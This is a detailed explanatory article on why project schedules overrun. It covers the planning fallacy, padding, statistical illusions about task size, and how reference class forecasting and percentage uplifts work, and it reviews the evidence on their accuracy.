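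Optimism can also look more common than it is because people tend to start the jobs they expect to be quick. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give the example of painting kitchen cabinets. Someone who realistically predicts all the sanding, priming and painting may decide that the old color is fine, so nobody finds out that the prediction was right. The effect can be large. Suppose several jobs will each take 10 days, and the estimates scatter evenly around that figure, with two-thirds of them between 7.4 and 13.5 days. If people start only the jobs with estimates below 10 days, those estimates will average 8 days and every job started will overrun, although the estimates as a whole were not too low.

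People's predictions also depend on how they are asked. In one study, people with a list of 12 errands and two hours available chose a number of errands that would have taken them about five hours. People seem to be more optimistic when asked how much they can do in a short time. In another study, 74 software professionals estimated the same programming tasks in either work hours or workdays. For the smaller task, the estimates in workdays came to 88 hours, and the estimates in hours came to 45. A result from one of these formats may not hold for the other.

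### Do larger tasks overrun more?

People usually overestimate how long very short tasks take. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) studied tasks lasting 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate those under two minutes and underestimate the longer ones, both when they predicted the time and when they remembered it. The two-minute boundary probably isn't fixed, because people's judgments drift towards the middle of the range they are used to. In an experiment on time perception, participants reproduced how long a circle stayed on a screen. They underestimated an interval of 847 milliseconds when it was the longest in the set, and overestimated it a week later when it was the shortest.

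Many studies of real projects also find that larger ones overrun more, but Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen warn that random error can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose a company has many tasks exactly like the 10-day task and estimates 10 days for each. By luck, half will take longer than 10 days and half will take less. An analyst who sorts them by actual duration will find that the "large" tasks took 15.7 days on average, an overrun of 57 percent, while the "small" tasks took 7.0 days and finished 30 percent early. The analyst would conclude that the company underestimates large tasks and overestimates small ones, even though the tasks and estimates were all identical.

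Sorting tasks by estimate can create the opposite illusion. If every task takes 10 days but the estimates vary by the same amount as the durations did in the last example, then on average the tasks with high estimates finish 30 percent early and those with low estimates overrun by 57 percent.

Published results follow this pattern. In a comparison of 13 studies, all seven that measured task size by actual time or cost found that larger tasks were underestimated more, while those that used estimated time or cost found little or no underestimation of larger tasks. The same effect could influence the 20 percent median overrun for projects of at least 100 hours, depending on whether those hours were estimated or actual.

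Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher sets the size of the task in advance. When people predicted how long they would take to count stacks of paper, they were more optimistic about the larger stacks. So the effect is real for small tasks, but these experiments are weak evidence of how much of it remains in a year-long project. Large projects also overrun for other reasons, including forgotten tasks and the mistake of adding up each task's most likely value.

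### How can estimates be padded and still too short?

People can pad an estimate and still finish late because the figure they believed before padding it may already have been too low. Suppose the thesis students had secretly added 50 percent to their most accurate predictions before giving a supervisor a date. They would have quoted about 51 days, and the average thesis would still have been more than four days late.

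Kahneman and Tversky wrote that when planners add a "slippage factor" to an optimistic figure, the result usually stays too close to the original, which acts as an anchor. Their explanation fits two people in the studies of software companies, the developer who padded to correct for personal optimism and the manager who found that deliberately raised estimates often turned out realistic. It fits Goldratt's account less well, because he assumes that people start with a figure they have an 80 or 90 percent chance of meeting.

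People may also be optimistic in private and cautious when they make a promise. Of the students who named a school project for the coming week, 62 had an outside deadline. On average, they predicted they would finish in 5.9 days, took 11.0, and had 12.9 before the work was due. They overran their predictions by 86 percent, yet four in five met the deadline. A project office that recorded only the deadlines would have seen punctual people with a little time to spare. Most planning fallacy experiments measure private predictions, whereas company records mostly contain promises.

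But an audience alone does not make people cautious. Their estimates depend on what they stand to lose or gain. The students who knew that researchers would check their predictions were no less optimistic, presumably because nothing happened to them if they were wrong. In the experiment by Lorko and colleagues, people gave longer estimates when a long estimate could earn them money.

The size of the work explains some of the conflict, because padding has mostly been found in single tasks and overruns mostly in whole projects. A developer can add two days to a one-day task while the project plan omits the work of joining the pieces together. But size can't explain all of it, because people finished even the hour-long computer tutorial later than they predicted.

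Who suffers when a project is late probably matters more. A project manager whose career would suffer from an overspend has good reason to estimate high. Someone who needs a project approved has reason to estimate low, since the penalty for a late finish comes years later and may fall on somebody else. Flyvbjerg quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered, "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

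Flyvbjerg and Kahneman have disagreed about how much underestimation is deliberate. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo had explained bad business forecasts by optimism. In 2003 Flyvbjerg objected in *Harvard Business Review* that they underrated the "cooking" of forecasts to get projects started. They replied that he was wrong to assume experts would learn from repeated overruns, so a long record of overruns did not rule out honest optimism. According to Flyvbjerg, he and Kahneman later agreed that both happen. Optimism should dominate when little is at stake, as in most laboratory experiments, and deliberate understatement should matter more as political and organisational pressure grows.

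This is a reasonable division, but it covers only pressure to lower estimates. Pressure to raise them can be just as strong once a project has been approved and somebody must answer for the date. The same manager might understate a schedule in March to win approval, then pad the individual tasks in June. Checking this would require three figures for the same piece of work: how long the person privately expected it to take, how long they told their manager it would take, and how long it took. The student experiments recorded the private expectation and the actual time, while company records usually contain only the estimate given to the manager and the actual time.

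## How does reference class forecasting correct an estimate?

Reference class forecasting corrects an estimate by using the outcomes of comparable finished projects, called the reference class. The planner doesn't need to know whether optimism, pressure from managers or padding distorted the estimate. Kahneman and Tversky proposed one procedure in 1977, and Flyvbjerg later developed a simpler one, which the UK government adopted. The two procedures can give very different answers for the same project.

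Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, explains the idea with a story about Kahneman, who was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members each estimated how long the work would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought his own team was slightly below average. He had known all this when he made his own estimate. The team finished after eight years. Kahneman later wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that such an accurate forecast "was surely a fluke", but that a well-chosen class does show roughly where the answer lies.

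### Moving an estimate towards the average

Kahneman and Tversky set out five steps for an expert and an analyst to work through together. Suppose a team expects its project to take 18 months.

1. Choose a reference class whose outcomes are known, or that the expert can judge with reasonable confidence.
2. Work out the average outcome and how much the outcomes vary. Say the projects in the class took 30 months on average.
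3. Ask for an intuitive estimate based on the details of this project, which here is 18 months.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict results, as a correlation between 0 (useless) and 1 (perfect). Say it is 0.4.
5. Move the estimate towards the class average, keeping only that fraction of the difference:

$$30 + 0.4 \times (18 - 30) = 25.2 \text{ months}$$

The team expects its project to take 12 months less than the class average of 30 months, and the formula subtracts 4.8 of those 12 months from the average. The forecast would equal the class average if the correlation were 0, and the team's own estimate of 18 months if it were 1.

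The correction is needed because people tend to make predictions as extreme as their impressions. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor who thinks only one novel in twenty is better than the manuscript on his desk will predict sales in the top 5 percent, even though he knows sales are hard to predict. A project that looks unusually quick will probably be quicker than average, but by less than it seems.

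The correlation is the hardest number to obtain. A company with records of past estimates and results can calculate it. Otherwise, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the expert could tell which of two projects would take longer. Doubling that share and subtracting 1 gives a rough value, so an expert who would be right seven times in ten has a correlation of about 0.4. Kahneman and Tversky warn that hindsight makes people overrate their foresight. In this example, using 0.2 instead of 0.4 would only raise the forecast from 25.2 months to 27.6.

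Reference class forecasting also corrects the range. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for one project is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times as wide as the range for its class, where $\rho$ is the correlation between estimates and outcomes. A correlation of 0.4 makes the project's range 92 percent as wide. If nine in ten projects in the class took between 16 and 48 months, a 32-month range, the range for this project should still be about 29 months wide, so knowing its details narrows the uncertainty very little.

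A well-known version of the correction formula contains a mistake. Collins, in *The outside view*, reproduces five steps that Lovallo and Kahneman published in 2003. In their example, a studio expects a film to earn $95 million, similar films average $40 million, and the correlation between predicted and actual earnings is 0.6. They move the estimate 60 percent of the way to the average and get $62 million. Kahneman and Tversky's rule keeps 60 percent of the difference between the estimate and the average, which gives $73 million. The 2003 version would replace a perfectly reliable prediction entirely with the average.

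The procedure corrects estimates that are too far from the average, but it assumes that estimates as a whole are centred on the right value, which may not be true of schedules. Suppose teams in this class usually estimated 20 months for projects that took 30. An 18-month estimate is then only 2 months shorter than usual, and if estimates vary as much as results do, the forecast should be about 29 months. Kahneman and Tversky suggest a check for this problem. The expert says what share of the class looked more promising than this project, and what share did better than the estimate. If many projects looked quicker but hardly any finished within 18 months, the formula will leave the forecast too low.

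### Adding an uplift

In Flyvbjerg's procedure, the planner identifies a class of similar past projects, establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and compares the new project with it. In practice, the outcomes are usually overruns, and the planner uses their distribution to find the uplift, the amount to add to the estimate, that gives an acceptable risk of being late. Kahneman and Tversky had already pointed out that projects too different to compare by cost may be comparable by how far they exceeded their budgets.

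Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*, applied the method to Switzerland's planned underground repository for radioactive waste. Their schedule class contained 200 projects, of which 177 were nuclear power stations and 23 were waste storage facilities. For each one, they compared the actual duration with the duration planned when the owners decided to build, and then sorted the overruns from smallest to largest. Half the projects had overrun by 40 percent or less, and 80 percent had overrun by 104 percent or less. These figures are the P50 and P80 uplifts. The calculation for a new project is

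$$\text{forecast} = \text{planned duration} \times (1 + \text{uplift})$$

For a similar project with a 24-month plan, their figures give these forecasts:

| Chance of finishing in time | Uplift | Forecast in months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 24 |
| 20% | 20% | 29 |
| 50% | 40% | 34 |
| 60% | 63% | 39 |
| 80% | 104% | 49 |
| 90% | 145% | 59 |

The uplifts are less precise than they look. Raising the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent takes another 20 percentage points of uplift, but going from 70 to 75 percent takes only one. This unevenness comes from gaps between the projects that happen to be in the records.

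The forecast is valid if the new project is as risky as the past projects in its class. Budzier and colleagues allow planners to adjust for a difference, but only with hard evidence, because otherwise optimism can bias the estimate again. The uplift also covers problems nobody has foreseen, because the past projects had unforeseen problems too.

The two procedures happen to agree on an 18-month estimate, because adding 40 percent to 18 also gives 25.2 months. For a 42-month estimate in the same class, Kahneman and Tversky's formula gives 34.8 months, while the uplift gives 58.8. Their formula treats an unusually long estimate as partly a mistake and shortens it. The uplift assumes that long and short estimates fall short by the same proportion. The uplift is more sensible if the 42-month project is bigger than the others in the class, while the formula suits a class of projects of about the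 same size.

A forecaster who applies an uplift accepts the team's view of how big the job is, but gives no weight to their belief that this project, unlike similar past projects, will finish on time.

### Published schedule uplifts

The UK government took up Flyvbjerg's method for large transport projects in 2004, and the first application was to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The uplifts published that year covered only costs. Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that Flyvbjerg and Budzier direct, added schedules when it prepared the Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). These are the international figures for projects at the full business case, the stage at which the government decides to build:

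| Project type | Projects | Mean overrun | P50 uplift | P80 uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 28% | 20% | 61% |
| Roads | 340 | 20% | 11% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 17% | 4% | 40% |
| Buildings | 112 | 32% | 5% | 68% |
| IT | 1,318 | 28% | 0% | 58% |
| Trains and other vehicles | 20 | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The means leave out the most extreme 5 percent of projects at each end. Half the IT projects finished on time or early, but one in five took at least 58 percent longer than planned. A 24-month IT plan therefore stays at 24 months at P50 and becomes 38 months at P80.

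The update also gives uplifts for two earlier stages of planning. The P50 uplifts are the same at every stage, but the P80 uplifts are higher at the earlier stages. At the middle stage, they are exactly 17 points higher than for the full business case for rail, roads, bridges and tunnels, buildings, and vehicles. Five separate sets of records are unlikely to produce the same difference, so the consultants probably applied one adjustment to all of them. The full business case figures are therefore safer to use.

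The Department for Transport's guidance, *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), adopts the cost uplifts but gives none for schedules. According to the department's page for the unit, a newer version has since replaced the May 2024 text, so planners should take cost figures from the newer version.

For public projects in general, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) tells planners to lengthen their timetables at the outset to correct for optimism. They should base the adjustment on past forecasting errors by their own organisation or similar bodies, and use the Treasury's generic values only if they have no such evidence. In HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, the generic starting increases for the duration of works are 4 percent for standard buildings, 39 percent for non-standard buildings, 20 percent for standard civil engineering, 25 percent for non-standard civil engineering, and 54 percent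 for equipment and development. These values come from the engineering firm Mott MacDonald's 2002 study of 50 large public projects. The official page, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013), shows no update since its publication.

The Treasury's starting values are averages, so they do not correspond to a P80. Planners may also reduce them as they deal with the causes of delay. In the Treasury's example, a specialist hospital with a 28-month plan starts at 39 months. Dealing with some of the risks lowers this to about 36 months, and by the time the client signs a contract it should ideally be 28.6 months, an uplift of only 2 percent. The Treasury wants independent checks before anyone claims such a reduction. This caution seems wise because the buildings in the 2020 update had a mean overrun of 32 percent even at the full business case, although half overran by 5 percent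 or less.

### Choosing the class

A reference class must contain projects that resemble the new one, and enough of them to show how much results vary, but these aims conflict. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher forecasting a book's sales. Other books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but there may be so few that the new one falls outside their range. All hardcover novels would give a reliable distribution, but they may have little in common with the new book. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that books on the same topic could be the best compromise.

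The best reference class is sometimes a group of projects that are less obviously similar to the planned one. Lovallo and Kahneman describe a chemical company planning a plant that will make a familiar product with a new technology. Its managers may think first of plants that make the same product, but chemical plants of any kind that used new technologies may be a better guide, because the new technology probably affects the outcome more than the product does.

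The choice of reference class can change the forecast a great deal. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019) found that 19 Canadian hydroelectric dams had overrun their schedules by 13 percent on average and 254 dams elsewhere by 43 percent, a statistically significant difference. Adding these average overruns to a 60-month plan for a new Canadian dam gives a forecast of 68 months with the Canadian class and 86 months with the foreign one.

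Oxford Global Projects recommends at least 20 projects, one more than the 19 here. Small classes give especially poor estimates of how large overruns can get, because only four of 20 projects lie above the P80. The P80 of a random sample of 20 will fall between the true P71 and the true P89 about two times in three. In the nuclear study, those percentiles correspond to uplifts of about 90 and 140 percent. With 200 projects, the range narrows to P77–P83.

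Analysts usually test whether several types of project differ, and combine them if the test finds no significant difference. Budzier and colleagues found median schedule overruns of 40 percent for power stations and 40 and 41 percent for the two kinds of waste storage, with no significant difference between them. But the storage groups contained only 9 and 14 projects, and a test on so few will miss all but large differences. The result gives no reason to separate the types, but it doesn't show that they carry the same risk. Because the storage groups are so small, the Swiss repository's schedule uplift depends mostly on power stations.

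The same problem arises with the UK transport figures. The 36 British IT projects had a P50 uplift of 51 percent and a P80 uplift of 140 percent, against 0 and 58 percent internationally. At P80, a 24-month British IT plan would become 58 months with the British class and 38 with the international one. The British class is large enough to use under the consultants' rule. The eight British rail projects had much smaller overruns than the international ones, but the consultants advise using the international class for rail because eight projects are too few. The Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review*, a later panel review of the government's appraisal methods, describes such adjustments as "of little value" unless they distinguish accurately between projects. That criticism concerned costs, but applying it to schedules would require narrower classes, which would make the uplifts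 more uncertain.

### Matching the uplift to the estimate

An uplift works only for the kind of estimate it was measured on. Suppose a company's teams privately expect their projects to take 20 months. Staff pad that figure, directors cut it, and the company approves 25 months, but the projects typically take 35. The recorded overrun is therefore 40 percent of the approved estimate. If a planner persuades the next team to give its private 20-month figure and adds 40 percent, the forecast is 28 months, which is seven months too short because the private figure needs an uplift of 75 percent.

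The corrected estimate is instead too long if the 40 percent overrun was measured against teams' private estimates. In that case, projects that teams privately expect to take 20 months take 28. Adding 40 percent to the padded estimate of 25 months gives 35 months, which is seven too many. Adding 12 percent would have been enough.

| Where the 40% was measured | Private figure | Approved schedule | Typical result | Wrong use of the uplift |
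|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved schedules, padded overall | 20 | 25 | 35 | Private figure: 28, too short |
| Private figures | 20 | 25 | 28 | Approved schedule: 35, too long |
| Approved schedules, cut below the private figure | 20 | 16 | 22.4 | Private figure: 28, too long |

In the last row, the directors cut more than the staff had added, so applying the uplift to the private figure gives a forecast that is too long. A planner therefore needs to know whether the approval process lengthens or shortens schedules overall. If approved schedules are longer than private figures by a proportion $k$, and the uplift measured on approved schedules is $u$, the right uplift for a private figure is $(1+u)(1+k)-1$. With the first row's numbers, this is $1.4 \times 1.25 - 1$, or 75 percent.

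The uplifts for nuclear and transport projects are based on overruns against the dates planned when the owners or the government approved the projects. Those overruns already reflect any padding or cuts in the planned dates, so the uplifts suit approved schedules and should not be added to a developer's private guess.

Contingency also makes it hard to apply an uplift to a schedule. For costs, the Department for Transport update removed contingency from the estimates before measuring overruns, and planners must apply the uplift to an estimate without it. The update describes no such step for schedules. Suppose a plan has 8 days of work and 7 days of contingency. A 40 percent uplift gives about 11 days if applied to the work alone and 21 if applied to the whole plan. The planner cannot tell which is right unless she knows whether the past schedules included contingency.

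Kahneman and Tversky's formula is less sensitive to padding than a percentage uplift because it uses the actual durations of past projects, whether or not their schedules were padded. Only padding in the new estimate affects the forecast, and the correlation reduces that effect. If the team secretly raises its estimate from 18 months to 22.5, the corrected forecast rises from 25.2 months to 27. With a 40 percent uplift, it rises from 25.2 months to 31.5, because the uplift multiplies the padding too. But when teams pad by different amounts, their estimates predict results less well, so the correlation has to come from estimates of the same kind as the new one.

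Applying an uplift can change the overruns it is calculated from. If the company with 25-month schedules starts approving 35 months, and projects still take 35, its new records will show no typical overrun. If a planner then drops the uplift as unnecessary, the 40 percent overruns will return. Estimators who know that head office adds 40 percent may also submit 18 months when they want 25, just as Berkun's commenter halved his estimates for a manager who doubled them.

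A company can avoid most of these errors by recording the team's private figure, the approved schedule before any uplift, and the actual duration for every project. It can then calculate separate uplifts for private figures and approved schedules, and recalculate both as people change how they estimate.

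## Does reference class forecasting make forecasts more accurate?

Reference class forecasting usually corrects estimates that are too low on average. There is less evidence that it improves the forecast for any one project, and most of that evidence concerns costs, not schedules. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles on the method, about three-quarters of them published since 2015. They found substantial evidence that it makes cost estimates more accurate, but also studies in which it made no difference or was less accurate than another method. The reviewers come from both sides of a long argument about the method, since Chantal Cantarelli has published with Flyvbjerg and Jeffrey Pinto has published with his critics.

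### What an uplift can correct

An uplift can remove the bias, or average miss, from a class of estimates, but the individual misses stay as scattered as before. If the average miss is $b$ and the standard deviation of the misses is $s$, both as a percentage of the original estimate, the typical (root-mean-square) miss is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + s^2}$$

and the best possible uplift reduces it to $s$. Suppose projects overrun by 38 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 40 points. An ideal uplift cuts the typical miss from 55 points to 40. If they overrun by only 4 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 22 points, the uplift cuts the miss from 22.4 points to 22, which nobody would notice. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, found the second pair of figures in Sweden, where he compared the final costs of 276 transport projects with the estimates at the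 government's final go-ahead.

In 2016, Fridgeirsson tested reference class forecasting on 110 Icelandic transport projects and saw no urgent need for the road administration to replace its own approach, which uses time series of past data. Cantarelli and colleagues suggest that the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate.

A test can also make the method look better than it is if the uplift is calculated from the same projects it is tested on. Suppose five projects overran by 0, 10, 40, 60 and 140 percent. With no uplift, the average miss is 50 points. Applying the median overrun of 40 percent as an uplift reduces it to 38. But a planner forecasting any one of these projects would have had records of only the other four. If she recalculates the median each time without the project in question, the average miss is 49 points, barely better than with no uplift. The difference shrinks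 as the class grows, but a fair test always leaves out the project being forecast.

### How the method compares with its rivals

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared the method with simulation and with earned value management, which forecasts a project's final cost and date from its progress so far. Reference class forecasting did best for both cost and time. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, the test used one construction project and four reference classes, ranging from construction projects in general to office finishing works. The method was the most accurate and stable, and the most timely (how early it gives a good forecast), but only when the class closely resembled the project.

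One project can't show how often reference class forecasting would beat the other methods. A planner also has to choose the reference class before knowing which one will work best. Reference class forecasting was certain to win on stability because it makes a single forecast before work starts and never changes it, while the other methods update theirs as progress reports come in.

Bayram and Al-Jibouri had far more data, from 420 completed public buildings in Turkey. They first compared ordinary cost estimates with the same estimates after an uplift, and the uplifted ones were closer to the final costs. In a second paper on the same buildings, they also tested simple linear regression and a kind of neural network. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate method when it started from rough early estimates based on floor area, but the other two were more accurate once the design was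 finished and detailed estimates were available. A third paper, on 369 buildings, again found that uplifts considerably improved the area-based estimates. This makes sense if early estimates are the most biased, since an uplift removes bias. All three papers measured errors in estimates of the final cost, so they are only indirect evidence about schedules.

Cantarelli and colleagues do not count how many of the 61 articles tested schedule forecasts, or how many tested forecasts on projects left out of the reference class. At least three of the 29 studies they summarise individually forecast durations as well as costs. These are a study by Batselier and Vanhoucke, Natarajan's study of offshore oil and gas projects, and a third study, which is the most informative about schedules.

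For that study, *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam asked 76 project managers in Belgium and Italy which properties make two projects similar. They then used the six best properties, alone and in combination, to sort 52 of the managers' projects into classes. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the uplift added to or removed from the original forecasts. The "larger uplift" also accounted for how much past forecast errors varied.

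| Properties used to define the class | Time | Time, larger uplift | Cost | Cost, larger uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.2 | −9.2 | +1.1 | −7.4 |
| 3 | +3.6 | −7.5 | +2.7 | −4.7 |
| 5 | +6.9 | −4.2 | +3.8 | −2.0 |
| 6 | +6.6 | −3.6 | +3.2 | −1.9 |
| Average of 1 to 6 | +4.3 | −6.4 | +2.6 | −4.1 |

The gains are modest, and larger for time than for cost. The larger uplift made forecasts worse in every row, and Servranckx and colleagues think it overcorrected. A generous uplift can still suit a planner who wants a safe date rather than the closest guess. A P80 schedule is supposed to be too long four times in five, so it will usually be further from the actual duration than a schedule based on the closest guess.

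The gains from adding properties are somewhat doubtful. Five properties with only two values each would divide 52 projects among as many as 32 classes, so many of the classes were probably tiny. The consultants who prepared the UK transport uplifts recommended at least 20 projects per class. *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, 2021), a journal article on the same 52 projects, used cross-validation, which does test forecasts on projects left out of the class. It also found that more properties made forecasts more accurate, but Cantarelli and colleagues note that the smaller classes made the results less reliable.

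Other methods have sometimes been more accurate than reference class forecasting. For nine American nuclear power plants being dismantled, traditional cost estimates could do better at moderate confidence levels, while reference class forecasting did better when planners wanted a figure they were very unlikely to exceed. On Australian road projects, building the contingency from individual risks was more accurate than a hybrid of reference class forecasting and a fixed contingency, although the sample was small. Natarajan found that machine learning models trained on reference class data significantly outperformed reference class forecasting. The uplift therefore works best as a starting point that planners can refine with knowledge of the project. The Department for Transport update also recommends combining the outside view with estimates built up from the details.

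That update also cites studies of nine and ten British offshore wind farms as evidence that the method makes projects more likely to finish on time and on budget. Adding time and money to a plan makes that more likely even when the forecast is poor. A team that adds 200 percent to every plan will meet nearly all its dates, but its forecasts will be very inaccurate.

### What happened where governments required it

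The UK has required the method for large public projects since 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) covers 39 British transport projects, each worth over $100 million, that the government approved after that date and that were completed before 2019. They exceeded their approved budgets by 5 percent on average. The 50 earlier public projects in Mott MacDonald's study had overrun by 38 percent.

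An uplift reduces recorded overruns even if nothing else changes, so budgets had to improve on this measure. Raising every budget by 31 percent would turn an average overrun of 38 percent into one of 5 percent. The fall therefore shows that British budgets became about right on average, which is useful, but it doesn't show that planners got better at predicting which projects would overrun. Costs still ranged from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. The comparison is also uneven, because the earlier group covered large public projects in general and the later one covered only transport. Park left out projects the government had cancelled, which probably included some of the worst.

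Because building techniques might have improved anyway, Park also looked at 68 large American transport projects from the same period, whose planners had used simulation instead. The American budgets were meant to have a 70 percent chance of being enough, but only 53 percent of the projects stayed within them. The British budgets were meant to have a 50 percent chance, and 62 percent of the projects stayed within them. The British result is consistent with the stated odds, since chance could easily produce 62 percent among 39 projects when the true figure is 50, but the American result is not. This is better evidence for the method than the fall from 38 to 5 percent, although the two countries differ in more than their forecasting methods. When Park adjusted the British budgets to the American level of caution, the average overrun was 12 points lower in Britain (p = 0.03). For roads alone,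 which made up most of the sample, the difference was less certain (p = 0.09).

None of this is evidence about finishing on time, because the Department for Transport applied the method only to costs.

Denmark soon followed the UK in using reference class forecasting. In January 2009, parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner to replace all the country's railway signals, a budget that Rail Net Denmark had set with this method. According to *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019), the organisation announced in November 2015 that the work was harder than expected, and its chief executive, its finance chief and the programme's director resigned soon afterwards. Over the next two years, the new managers announced that they would spend the whole reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late, and deliver less than planned.

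Themsen argues that the method cannot bypass bias, because people with their own interests produce every estimate. His case study is a useful warning but weak evidence about accuracy. A budget with an 80 percent chance of being enough should fail one time in five, so a single failure can't show that the forecast was wrong. The case does show that a project with a careful cost forecast can still finish late. It also shows a gap in studies that measure only costs, because a project can stay close to its budget by delivering less.

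An accurate average does not guarantee better decisions either. Jenkins and colleagues examined 57 hydropower dams that the World Bank helped finance between 1975 and 2015. Reference class forecasting would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that were worth building. Overall, it would not have improved the dams' economic performance.

### Bias, deception or honest error?

Flyvbjerg and his critics disagree about why projects overrun. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) argue that the root cause is behavioural bias, which includes both honest optimism and deliberate understatement, rather than scope changes or complexity. Flyvbjerg's main argument is that honest mistakes should produce about as many underruns as overruns, whereas overruns are much more common.

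Flyvbjerg and colleagues were replying to Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who had described Flyvbjerg's findings as "fake news". Love and his colleagues attribute most overruns to complexity, uncertainty and the limits of forecasting. They note that estimators can be too pessimistic, and that teams make the estimates on large projects, so one person's optimism may not carry through to the final figure. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui want to measure overruns from the contract price. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure them from the budget at the formal decision to build, because they want to know whether decision-makers were well informed. They accept that the contract price is the right baseline for judging contractors.

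Much of the disagreement comes from measuring costs over different periods. Andalib and Mills, in *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns*, describe a study of 12 Norwegian projects with exceptionally high overruns. Costs rose by about 350 percent before construction and about 45 percent during it. In Sweden, Eliasson tracked 292 projects in the national investment plans from 2010 to 2022. The average cost estimate rose by almost 60 percent between a project's first appearance in a plan and the point when it was ready to start. Researchers who measure overruns from the contract price miss nearly all of that increase.

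Even complete records of a cost increase can leave its cause unclear. The first estimate for the Oslo Opera House left out the cost of rebuilding the surrounding roads, which became a separate project and cost more than the opera house. One researcher could classify this omission as scope growth and another as deliberate understatement. Scope growth and optimism also overlap when planners could have seen from past projects that the scope would grow.

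Eliasson's best objection is that overruns do not prove that estimates were biased. Governments that pick projects partly because they look cheap suffer from the winner's curse, just as clients who take the lowest bid do. The Swedish figures suggest another innocent explanation. The most common change in the early estimates was close to zero, and half the estimates rose by 20 percent or less, but a minority rose by very large amounts. Eliasson thinks planners estimated the most likely cost instead of the average, which produces overruns for the same reason as adding up the modes of the 10-day tasks.

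His data cannot show how much of the increase comes from selection, because the projects the government turned down have no final costs to compare with their estimates. The data do suggest that large increases can occur without much deception by the planners. The Swedish Transport Administration's budget does not depend on its estimates for individual projects, so it has little reason to understate them. But the government sometimes orders it to include projects before anyone has assessed them in detail, which gives outside promoters an opportunity to exaggerate.

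Flyvbjerg's original sample of 258 transport projects has the opposite weakness, because it shows how large the overruns were and that the errors mostly went one way, but not what the planners believed. It includes only projects with usable data, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues admit it is probably not representative. They argue that it understates the problem, because managers of badly run projects are less likely to keep good records or share them. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the missing projects.

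Many studies of other causes rely on opinion. Andalib and Mills reviewed 108 papers on cost overruns and found that 66 used questionnaires or interviews, mostly asking practitioners to rate a list of causes. Such ratings show what practitioners blame, and a manager who lowered a figure to win approval is unlikely to give a high score to misleading the client. Ika, Love and Pinto have since argued that bias and error together explain overruns better than either does alone. That is a sensible position on this evidence, but no study has measured the share of each.

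A planner who only wants a forecast can often ignore the dispute over why forecasts are inaccurate, as long as the same causes stay equally strong. But the cause matters if people can respond to the uplift. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that the method had little potential where political pressure was the main reason for inaccurate forecasts. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it could also reduce deliberate understatement, provided an independent agency did the checking. Park considers the British results evidence for Kahneman's view.

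Eliasson thinks the more serious problem is that governments commit to projects too early and then rarely cancel them. An uplift does not solve this. If three roads in the same class have estimates of 100, 110 and 120 million, adding 40 percent to each leaves the same road looking cheapest, even if its estimate is the one that is badly wrong. He would rather investigate more projects than the government can afford to build and drop the ones that turn out to be poor value.

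### What averages hide, and how people respond

Critics also object that a reference class averages away the reasons why projects overran. Suppose half the roads in a class crossed rock and met their schedules, while the other half crossed soft ground and overran by 40 percent. An uplift of 20 percent is then 20 points wrong for every road. A planner who has surveyed the ground should use the matching half of the class. Without a survey, 20 percent is a reasonable compromise. The objection is strongest when the procedure makes planners ignore something relevant they know about the project. Servranckx and colleagues found gains from adding properties, which suggests that such knowledge helps until the classes become too small.

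The average can also mislead when a few extreme cases dominate it. In the Swedish data, costs rose by 60 percent on average, but by only 20 percent for the typical project. A planner who added 60 percent to an early estimate would therefore have made the typical project's forecast a third too high. Using the median avoids this error but underestimates the total cost of a programme.

Averages also make it hard to give a team credit for reducing its risks. If engineers survey the ground early, the project should need a smaller uplift than past projects that had no early survey. Cantarelli and colleagues point out that the method gives planners no way to work out how much smaller. Love and Pinto add that planners cannot use past records to measure uncertainty about kinds of events that have never happened. An uplift covers surprises that are about as frequent and costly as those on past projects,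 but it does not protect against much worse ones.

When people submit lower estimates because they expect an uplift, they can also set off an escalating cycle. Suppose a promoter wants approval for a 20-month schedule, although projects like it always take 28 months. There is no uplift at first, but head office then sets each uplift from the latest recorded overrun, and the promoter lowers the submitted estimate to cancel the uplift.

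| Round | Uplift | Months submitted | Months approved | Months taken | Recorded overrun of submitted figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20.0 | 20 | 28 | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 14.3 | 20 | 28 | 96% |
| 3 | 96% | 10.2 | 20 | 28 | 174% |

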